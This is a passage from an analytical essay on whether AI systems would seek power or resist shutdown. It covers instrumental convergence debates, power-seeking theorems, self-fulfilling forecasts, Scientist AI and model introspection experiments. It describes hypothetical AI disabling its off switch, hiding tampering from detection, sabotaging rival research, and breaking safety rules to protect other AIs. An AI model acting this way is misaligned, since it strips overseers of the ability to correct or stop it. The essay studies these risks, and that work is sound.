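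Zador objected that attacking people would be risky for a robot, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot too powerful to worry about retaliation would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things Russell wants to avoid. Zador was right that violence would rarely be the best plan. But a robot needs only one easy, low-risk way to avoid shutdown, so the harmless alternatives he described make resistance more likely.

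One of LeCun's replies was that the motive ends with the task, so people can turn the robot off once it has delivered the coffee. The calculation supports this, since *R* falls to zero on delivery. But the reply helps much less with tasks that last for years. Even a short task can be hard to finish for good if the system wants to be certain it has succeeded. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of a powerful AI that has to dust exactly one room and uses huge resources to recheck its work.

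LeCun also argued that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If a safeguard proved inadequate, he said, people would correct the machine's objective, much as they use education and laws to correct one another's behaviour. He expected this to be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. He also said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones.

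Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time. His example was social media software that maximised clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, which he took as evidence that correction works. Russell still saw the case as evidence that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought they disagreed about whether people can close the gap between the objectives they set and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but that Russell was not.

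Both readings of the Facebook case are reasonable, but Facebook's software had no way to oppose the change. A system that understood engineers were about to change its objective could have the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown, since either would stop it from achieving its current goal. LeCun's plan therefore works best if people find the mistake before the system is capable enough to interfere. He pointed out that AI systems in 2019 could not devise new strategies in the real world, because developers trained them in advance and they then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. Developers still do most training in advance, but agents can now make and revise plans while they work.

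In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry proposes a stricter safeguard. He thinks developers should give AI systems only conditional goals with time limits, and might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. This penalty grows with the value of the task, unlike a fixed one. Suppose the rule detects tampering with probability *q*. Disabling the switch is then worth (1 − *q*)*R* − *c*, so the robot does it only when *c* < (*p* − *q*)*R*. If *q* is at least *p*, the robot never disables the switch, however much the coffee is worth. But with *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.05 and *R* = 10, it disables the switch whenever *c* is below 0.5.

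The rule also makes concealment valuable, because the robot gains by lowering *q*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the same difficulty in training. Power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn reward, so penalizing the cases that people notice could reward a system for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

### Counting goals

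Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, not only the coffee robot's. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim using a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chances of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

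Suppose an agent reaches a fork. The left branch leads to one end state and the right branch to three, and the agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. If someone draws a reward for each end state independently from the same distribution, all four are equally likely to have the highest reward. The right branch is therefore best three times in four, even though nobody gave the agent a preference for having options.

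The theorem holds without assuming that rewards are drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues generalise this reasoning to show that if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger side as favour the smaller.

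"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from that state onward if it acted optimally, across a range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

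In the model, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost ends the game, while moving away keeps thousands of later states within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does better to stay alive, even if the rewards are nothing like the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

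#### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much anyone can learn by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the fork example, if the left branch led to five shutdown states, each with a different screen colour, that branch would be best five times in eight.

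If one accepts that result, developers could prevent the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would see the five forms of shutdown as practically the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that accepting it means no longer using counts of states to predict what agents will do. The objection is a good one, because the theorem counts how many arrangements of rewards favour each option, and that count depends on how someone divides the world into states. It doesn't affect the coffee calculation, which starts from a particular goal.

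His other main criticism is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, even if it would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of those values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Developers who want obedient systems, for instance, don't choose rewards at random.

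Training also doesn't usually produce an optimal policy, which is one that makes the best choice in every state, including states that never came up in training. A neural network learns from a limited number of attempts, and training stops long before its behaviour is perfect. Turner and colleagues note that even policies that outperform people are rarely optimal in complicated tasks, and that in most real tasks the system can't observe everything that matters. A trained network might therefore never learn to protect its off switch, even where doing so would increase its reward, or it could learn a habit of avoiding shutdown that brings it no reward. The theorem describes the incentives in an environment but doesn't establish whether training leads a system to act on them.

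### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that because power would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to seek it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that these two claims need separate support. Thorstad draws the same distinction, using himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

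Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Most people want to be paid for their work, but far fewer would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly any try to rule the world.

In his own analysis, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that some choices become more likely but not certain. For example, such an agent tends to keep its options open. But he argues that disempowering people could reduce those options, for example because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

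*The Veto Variable* replies that the argument doesn't need random desires. If people can override a system, that hinders its goal, whatever the goal is, so the system has an incentive to remove the override. The paper concedes to Gallow that nobody can predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. In the coffee example, *pR* is positive for almost any goal, but the robot's choice depends on whether *pR* is larger than *c* + *d*.

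In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed. She said that a person who goes to fetch someone a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument makes a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

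Mitchell is right that intelligence doesn't make people pursue errands regardless of the consequences. But people fetching coffee look before they cross the road, and they would do so to finish the errand even if they didn't fear injury. They take only small precautions because one cup of coffee is worth little and because they care about many things that a grab for resources would damage. In the calculation, *R* is small and *d* is enormous. It is plausible that an AI system would realise survival is useful, as Hinton claims, but how it acts on that realisation depends on its other values, and it doesn't automatically have the values of the person in Mitchell's example.

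Defenders of the catastrophic claim usually argue that developers will fail to give AI systems the right values. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and proposed this plan, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. He argues that developers no longer need to specify goals as crude formulas for systems with this much moral understanding.

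His example is good evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan when a user describes it, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do midway through a long task when nobody has raised the moral question.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but says the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is roughly what we would expect if goals differ mainly in which kind of power they require, since an agent that controls nearly everything has every kind.

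### Whether real systems reason this way

Drexler objects that the argument assumes a system that acts on final goals of its own. When a system with only responsive agency translates a document or designs a bridge, it has no goal that outlasts the request, so it has no reason to protect itself afterwards.

This removes much of the danger from short requests. But the coffee robot had no standing goals either, only one task that someone else gave it, and the calculation applied for as long as that task lasted. Drexler's point is therefore strongest when people divide work into small pieces and check the results in between, and weaker the longer an agent has to work on its own. An agent that runs a project for months needs something that works like a lasting goal to keep its steps consistent.

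Heylighen makes a different objection, based on the frame problem, which is the difficulty of finding the few facts that matter to a decision among the endless facts about a situation. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to compare. Acting in the physical world is even more open-ended. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs, burrowing rodents and endless other threats. The solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites brings a risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that an AI obsessed with a single goal could never achieve the instrumental goals that would make it dangerous.

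The robot can notice one switch without a complete list of obstacles, though Heylighen is right that no system can remove every possible one. Chess also has too many possibilities to search in full, so chess programs search a tiny, well-chosen part of them. Organisms face the frame problem too, and Heylighen describes the shortcuts they evolved to deal with it. Even though the frame problem rules out perfect planning, a system's plans can still be good enough to do harm.

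He has a better argument about how language models choose their steps. They produce continuations that seem plausible given human writing, rather than searching for whatever would maximise a score, and he thinks this filters out monstrous steps before the model considers them. If someone asks a language model to design the most productive paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, even if that were technically feasible. This probably holds for plans that almost everyone would find absurd. But keeping a job running until it is finished, or making a backup before someone wipes a disk, is an ordinary step that appears in many technical documents. A plausibility filter could therefore let through the mild forms of self-protection that are predicted to follow from having a goal.

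The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo has another objection to Hinton's reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that a system that really cared about its existence "would not care about completing your goals first and existing second". Quanta concludes that self-preservation must be a core goal, not a subgoal. That may be true of caring in the enactivists' sense, but the coffee robot doesn't need to care in that sense to disable its off switch.

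### Why an AI might not improve itself

Salib, a law professor, accepts instrumental convergence and uses it to dispute one item on Bostrom's list, the drive to self-improve. Many accounts of catastrophe assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so repeatedly, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that a very capable AI might threaten people.

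His example is an AI that developers rewarded for making paperclips. It earned reward in training by bending metal, so it came to value doing that for its own sake. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' standard but a disaster by the first AI's, because it will use up the available metal on something the first AI doesn't value. The same could happen if the first AI retrained itself instead of building a separate system.

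Other methods have problems too. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is that *it* should bend as much metal as possible, each copy is a competitor. Running on faster hardware is less risky for its goals, but might require building a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

He argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor the goals it wants. He expects AI to recognise the risk first, because most people can follow the argument but only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to control a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if the AI systems could decide.

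Salib's prediction applies only to AI systems with goals that they want to protect. A system that merely carries out requests would have no reason to refuse to help build a more capable successor, since it has no lasting goal for the successor to threaten. Salib also grants that people could go on building more capable systems themselves. Systems that do have goals to protect would be dangerous in other ways. He suggests that they might sabotage human research to prevent more capable rivals, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. If he is right, one route to catastrophe is less likely, but AI systems are no less inclined to protect themselves. His argument also shows that two instrumental goals, keeping one's goals and becoming more capable, can conflict.

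### The evolutionary objection again

Carlsmith hypothesizes, without any reference to ancestry, that agents that are intelligent, strategic and able to plan in suitable ways will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. Rejecting this requires showing that AI systems won't plan in that way or that their objectives will make power not worth seeking, and the fact that they never evolved establishes neither. Many critics see the fear of power-seeking AI as a projection of human nature. Boudry writes that people look into "the silicon mirror" and mistake their own reflection for the machine's future. Projection may explain why the fear comes so easily, but it doesn't refute the argument that power is useful to such agents.

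A stronger version of the objection relies on the control people have over how they build AI. Some people warn that AI could do to humans what humans did to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith grants that the cases differ in an important way, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control many aspects of how they build AI systems. On this version, the missing evolutionary history matters because it lets developers aim for systems that have limited tasks, accept correction and care about the people around them.

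Carlsmith leaves open whether this control will be adequate, and calls comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, but it produced people who care about food, sex and friendship for their own sake. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving to guarantee that their descendants would be 20 per cent more fertile.

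Training can go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

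## Whether predicting text creates motivation

The coffee robot has a reason to protect itself because a shutdown would interrupt its task. A language model in pretraining has no such task. Whether pretraining can still produce motivation depends partly on what it rewards and what the training text contains.

### What the loss rewards

The loss, which is the technical name for the training penalty, is an average over all the tokens in the text. For a text of *N* tokens,

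*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the network with weights *θ* assigned to that token after receiving all the tokens before it.

Suppose the words "a cup of" appear many times, followed by "tea" in 70 per cent of cases and "coffee" in the other 30. A network that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. If it gives "tea" 0.9, the loss rises to 0.765, because the larger penalty when "coffee" appears outweighs the gain on "tea". A probability of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest report gets the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the logarithmic score, a standard example, is this loss with the sign reversed.

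The loss rewards matching what people write, including their mistakes. If most writers get a date wrong, the network lowers its loss by predicting the wrong date.

The loss doesn't reward the network for influencing anyone. Developers collected the text before training, so every *x*ₜ in the formula is a constant. At each position the network receives the real earlier tokens, not its own guesses, so its guess about the fifth word doesn't affect the sixth or make later words easier to predict. The remaining loss of 0.611 after "a cup of" reflects real variation in what people wrote, which the network can't change.

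A language model's predictions can affect the text used to train later models, because people post its output online and developers collect some of it. But the first model's training is over by then, so the effect doesn't change its weights.

### The predictor and its characters

The output of a base model can still read like the words of someone with strong goals. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) explains this with a 2022 proposal by the pseudonymous writer janus that a text predictor is best understood as a simulator. To predict a conversation well, the network has to model whatever produced it, including the speakers' thoughts. The speakers it generates are characters, which janus calls "simulacra." They can have any goals, and the same network can then produce a character with the opposite goals.

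Predicting what happens to a character can differ greatly from sharing the character's goals. The hero of an adventure story wants to get home safely, but such stories usually contain enemies, so a network that predicts them well will add some. If the network shared the hero's goal, it would do better to end the story with the hero walking home unharmed.

On this view, the hero may have goals while the story lasts, but the network that writes the story has none of them. This is less reassuring about the characters than about the network, because people can act on what a character writes. Bereska and Gavves mention the chatbot that convinced a Google engineer in 2022 that it was sentient and asked for help to break out. Readers would expect a trapped character to plead for help, so good prediction is enough to explain the plea, but it still affected the engineer.

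Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejects the word "simulator" and argues that predicting a person can take more ability than being one. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers. A scientist can run an experiment and then report the result, but a network predicting the report has to anticipate the result without running anything. Yudkowsky also imagines an actress who reproduces a person's errors exactly, and who must be less error-prone than that person because she has to work out which errors to make. He concludes that it would be surprising if networks solved this harder problem by thinking as people do.

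Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the nature of a training task doesn't settle what kind of thing the trained network is. Others thought it made no sense to call prediction harder than "being a human", since human tasks have no upper limit of difficulty either. Neither objection refutes the narrower claim that the loss continues to reward improvement after a network reaches human ability. A character could therefore be more capable than any of the people whose writing it resembles. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that a system which merely imitated human goals could still outperform people, because many copies of it could run in parallel and communicate very quickly.

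Greater ability doesn't by itself create motivation. A psychiatrist can predict a patient's compulsions without sharing them. But calling a network a "next-token predictor" doesn't show that it has no goals. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that, at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sensation. People can be described this way and still have plenty of goals.

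A more speculative possibility is mesa-optimisation. A network that has to predict the next line of a long proof might benefit from an internal process that sets subgoals and decides what to work out first. Such a process could in principle come to pursue something other than accurate prediction. The loss gives no reason to expect any particular goal of this kind, but it depends only on the network's predictions, so it wouldn't penalise a hidden goal that left them unchanged.

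### Drives copied from people

Evolution can affect a language model through its training data. Natural selection gave people a fear of death and an interest in status. People with those motives wrote memoirs, novels and angry letters, and a network lowers its loss by predicting what such people write next. The reassuring argument's first assumption is that strong drives come only from selection. That may be true of how drives originate, but an AI system could still acquire them by copying them from people.

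In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel" and accepts that it can produce problematic behaviour in a range of contexts. He thinks the danger is limited because learned patterns are "contextual and modifiable" in ways that an organism's drives are not. Both points are plausible, but they are less reassuring than they first appear.

The patterns depend on context. A model filling in an invoice won't show anything like a fear of death. But an agent that finds an email about its own replacement is in a situation that often leads to resistance in human writing. The training text also includes much science fiction in which machines refuse to be switched off. So a drive copied from this text may appear in the situation where people most need the agent to cooperate.

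A model's output also becomes part of its context. Suppose the text so far leaves a 95 per cent chance that the speaker is a compliant clerk and a 5 per cent chance that it is someone determined to survive. By chance, the model then produces a line that the second speaker is ten times as likely to write. The odds of the second speaker rise from 5:95 to 50:95, or about 34 per cent. Another such line raises the chance to 84 per cent. Networks need not carry out this exact calculation, but good prediction requires something like it, because what a speaker has already said is evidence of who is speaking. A pattern that starts by chance can therefore sustain itself through a long task.

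Drexler is right that developers can modify a copied pattern, but they first have to think of the situations in which it matters. A base model can produce many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on helpful answers makes the speakers who would give such answers more likely. But a thousand answers about recipes and spreadsheets do little to favor an assistant that would accept replacement over one that would resist it, since both would write the same recipes. Examples in which an assistant learns that it will be replaced and helps with the handover would do much more.

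Bereska and Gavves describe a further difficulty, the Waluigi effect. After developers train a model to have a desirable property such as helpfulness, users may find it easier to draw out the exact opposite. One possible reason is that fiction often pairs a virtuous character with a corrupt one who pretends to be virtuous, so evidence that the model is playing the first is also partly evidence that it is playing the second. The effect became known through an online essay in 2023, and controlled comparisons would be needed to establish how strongly it applies to current assistants.

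Some behaviour is easier to explain by imitation than by reasoning from a goal. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of "peer preservation", in which an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This is risky for the system and doesn't seem to help with its user's task. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have no reason to save another robot. But human writing is full of people who take risks for their friends, so a character drawn from that writing might do the same. *AI Safety* claims only that imitation could explain the behaviour, and says caution is appropriate because a test scenario can itself suggest loyalty.

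People also write about retiring gladly, obeying orders they dislike and dying for a cause. A model trained to predict text learns these patterns too, so imitation doesn't favour self-preservation in every character. The model can imitate the range of human motives, and later training and the immediate context determine which appear. A character could also reason about the fact that a model is producing it, which falls under reflection.

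### Forecasts that make themselves true

The argument that prediction gives no reason to influence the world depends on the text being fixed. But a forecast can affect what it predicts when people read it and act on it. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once.

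In a version with simpler numbers, most customers stay calm if the published forecast is below 50 per cent, and the chance of a run is 30 per cent. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, they panic, and the chance is 98 per cent.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.935 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.519 |
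| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

Two forecasts, 0.30 and 0.98, are self-consistent, since each is correct once the newspaper has printed it, and an honest forecaster could give either. But the loss at 0.98 is less than a sixth of the loss at 0.30, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system that chose its forecasts for their score would therefore forecast 0.98 and cause the run that ruins the bank, even if it had no hostility to banks. Even the inaccurate forecast of 0.60 scores better than the honest 0.30.

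In this example the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, meaning that it almost never matches the actual chance once it is published. Suppose the chance of a run rises steadily from 30 per cent if the newspaper forecasts 0 per cent to 80 per cent if it forecasts 100 per cent. The only self-consistent forecast is then 60 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.673. Printing 82 per cent would raise the actual chance to 71 per cent and lower the expected loss to 0.638. The AI would score better by exaggerating, even though an honest forecast would score best if nobody read the newspaper.

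*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it for questions with two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also find rules for two outcomes that keep the error as small as desired, if the forecast's effect on the outcome is limited. They prove that no proper rule can do this for three or more outcomes, so changing the score is not a general solution.

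#### Why pretraining doesn't choose the panic

Ordinary pretraining avoids the problem in a different way. Let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability of a run after the newspaper publishes the forecast *p*, and let *ℓ* be the expected loss. When *f* changes smoothly, the effect of a small change in the forecast has two parts:

d*ℓ*/d*p* = ∂*ℓ*/∂*p* + (∂*ℓ*/∂*f*) × *f*′(*p*)

A predictor can become more accurate by adjusting its forecasts to match the facts or by influencing events so that its forecasts come true. Pretraining compares the network's probabilities with text that already exists, so it rewards only the first and never rewards a forecast for its effect on readers.

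This remains true if a developer repeatedly retrains the network on what happened after its earlier forecasts, as long as each round treats those events as given. If the network starts by forecasting a 0.20 chance of a run, customers stay calm, runs happen 30 per cent of the time, and the forecast moves to 0.30. If it starts at 0.60, customers panic and the forecast moves to 0.98. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such procedures lead to self-consistent forecasts, and which one they reach depends on the starting point. The network can still end up predicting a panic, but the training isn't biased towards panics.

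Selecting networks by their results would introduce a preference for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a developer runs ten versions of a network on live questions for a year and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A version that tended to announce bank runs would have an advantage, because the announcements would help cause the runs and its forecasts would come true more reliably. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy on live forecasts would create the same pressure. This could happen without anyone wanting a bank run or noticing that the process favours them.

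People disagree about whether a capable predictor might look for self-fulfilling forecasts without such selection. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (Maxwell, 2019), a reply to Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic, suggested that the machine's model of the world might include the machine as just another object. It would then have no particular reason to work out which of its own answers would come true. One commenter answered that training favours simple models, and that a network which already contains a procedure for making predictions wouldn't need a separate description of a machine that makes the same predictions. Another thought that training would favour a model that could find self-fulfilling answers if its predictions affected the data used to judge it, but agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if developers trained it only on data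 it couldn't affect and then froze its weights. For pretraining, these training conditions seem to matter more than the machine's self-knowledge.

A feedback loop can also form without any search inside the machine. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular and the machine's forecasts improve, creating a routine that no one planned.

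#### Whether an oracle has a drive for accuracy

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Some people argue that even an oracle must have a drive for accuracy, because its answers would be useless without one. On this argument, a powerful oracle would try to make its answers come true. It might guide its listeners towards a simpler and more predictable future, and it would protect itself and its answers from interference.

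The argument depends on equating being accurate with acting to bring about accuracy. A thermometer is accurate because its makers calibrated it, not because it keeps the temperature steady. Pretraining calibrates a network in a similar way, by removing tendencies that led to bad predictions on existing text. A system with a drive for accuracy would seek easier questions if it could influence its inputs, and it would resist a shutdown that prevented further predictions. Training that selected forecasts by their results could produce such behaviour, so the argument applies to some possible oracles, but not to all of them.

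### Scientist AI

Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate with Russell and LeCun, has since proposed building systems that neither imitate people nor pursue results. He and his colleagues call this design "Scientist AI" in their 2025 paper. One component generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Both account for uncertainty. The researchers propose using the system to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and study how to build more capable AI safely.

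To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the original design can use questions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In the bank example, the question becomes how likely a run would be if the newspaper had printed nothing.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. To avoid imitation, they change the form of the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue a sentence such as "our bank is completely sound". Their system would instead receive a record that a particular person wrote this sentence on a particular date. It would have to estimate separately whether the bank is sound, and use that estimate to help explain why the person wrote the sentence. Likewise, it would treat a character's plea to stay alive as evidence about the character and the author, rather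 than as a pattern to continue.

They also require "consequence-invariant" training, meaning that training may not favour a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out the ten-version contest and reinforcement learning towards results in the world. The system can still predict the consequences of an answer. If several forecasts would each come true, ordinary program code around the predictor chooses between them by criteria that people can inspect. A designer could write this code to print 0.30 or to give no forecast, and would still be choosing an outcome for the bank, but openly.

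The 2026 paper also offers a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such reassurances.

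The formula's accuracy depends on those two numbers, which nobody has measured for a real system. A single hidden goal could cause many false reassurances at once, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent errors would be wrong. The paper argues that training does not directly favour such a goal, which is reasonable but leaves open how far training could favour one by accident. The paper also specifies what converting the data must achieve but gives no finished method, and sorting the world's writing into claims and facts would be a large task.

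The most practical objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the best, and repeat. The programmer supplies the goal, so the predictor doesn't need to want it. If the goal is to deliver coffee and one of the listed actions disables the off switch, an accurate predictor will estimate that this action makes delivery more likely. The agent then has a reason to protect itself, even though pretraining gave it no drive to do so.

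Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their 2026 guarantees cover goals the predictor itself might have, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of it. They propose also using the predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the system estimates how much the action would raise the risk of specified harms, and blocks it if the increase exceeds a set limit. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining such predictions with independent verification and operational controls. The agent's operators would have to keep the guardrail on even when it blocked profitable actions.

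## What reflection would add to a text predictor

A base model can already write dialogue for a character who claims to be a language model, because people have written a lot about language models. Some people think a capable system that reasons about itself might go further, realising what it is, finding that it wants something its developers never intended, and starting to act on that. Reflection would then give the system the lasting motivation that pretraining doesn't.

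"Reflection" covers three abilities that can occur separately. Suppose an agent writes software for a company and often leaves security holes.

- **Knowing facts about itself.** The agent can state that its code is often insecure.
- **Detecting its internal states.** Something in the network registers that the agent is guessing at a line of code, and the agent can report this.
- **Judging and revising its goals.** The agent concludes that it has given too much weight to speed, and gives more to security from then on.

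People don't always manage all three either. A smoker can know that cigarettes are dangerous and notice each craving as it starts, and still not quit. The arguments about danger depend mainly on whether a system can revise its goals, but most experiments study the other two abilities.

### Knowing facts about oneself

In an influential 2025 test, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a tendency without naming it. For instance, they trained a model to choose a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, then asked it to describe its attitude to risk. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. The models' answers matched their training in 100 per cent of cases for risky choices and 82 per cent for insecure code. For models trained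 to manoeuvre a user into saying "ring" or "spring", the figures were 72 and 68 per cent.

Bozoukov and colleagues also tested how little training this takes. They changed a single layer of the network, replacing its weights *W* with *W* + *αBA*, where *B* is one column of numbers, *A* is one row and *α* sets the size of the change. For any input, this change can only shift the layer's output along the direction of *B*. The results were 100, 85, 66 and 56 per cent, nearly as good as before.

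This suggests that a constant push towards risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The answer would be accurate even if the model had never examined its choices. The self-knowledge was also specific to each domain. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying the risk direction to the questions about code produced fitting answers only about a fifth of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts.

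Some results are harder to explain this way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions by applying randomly generated weights to several features. The model could later report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Song and colleagues replied that a model best predicts models similar to it, and that none is more similar to it than itself.

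Models can also describe their faults. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites evidence that such models' self-ratings track how misaligned they are. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the self-descriptions change again after researchers retrain the models to behave well. The models stayed misaligned until that retraining, even though they could already describe the fault.

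### Detecting internal states

Asking a model what it is thinking proves little, because it could imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training text. Lindsey therefore added known patterns to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, the numbers they compute while processing text, and checked whether their reports changed. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern and asked whether it detected anything.

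An answer counted only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they hadn't simply made it more agreeable. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

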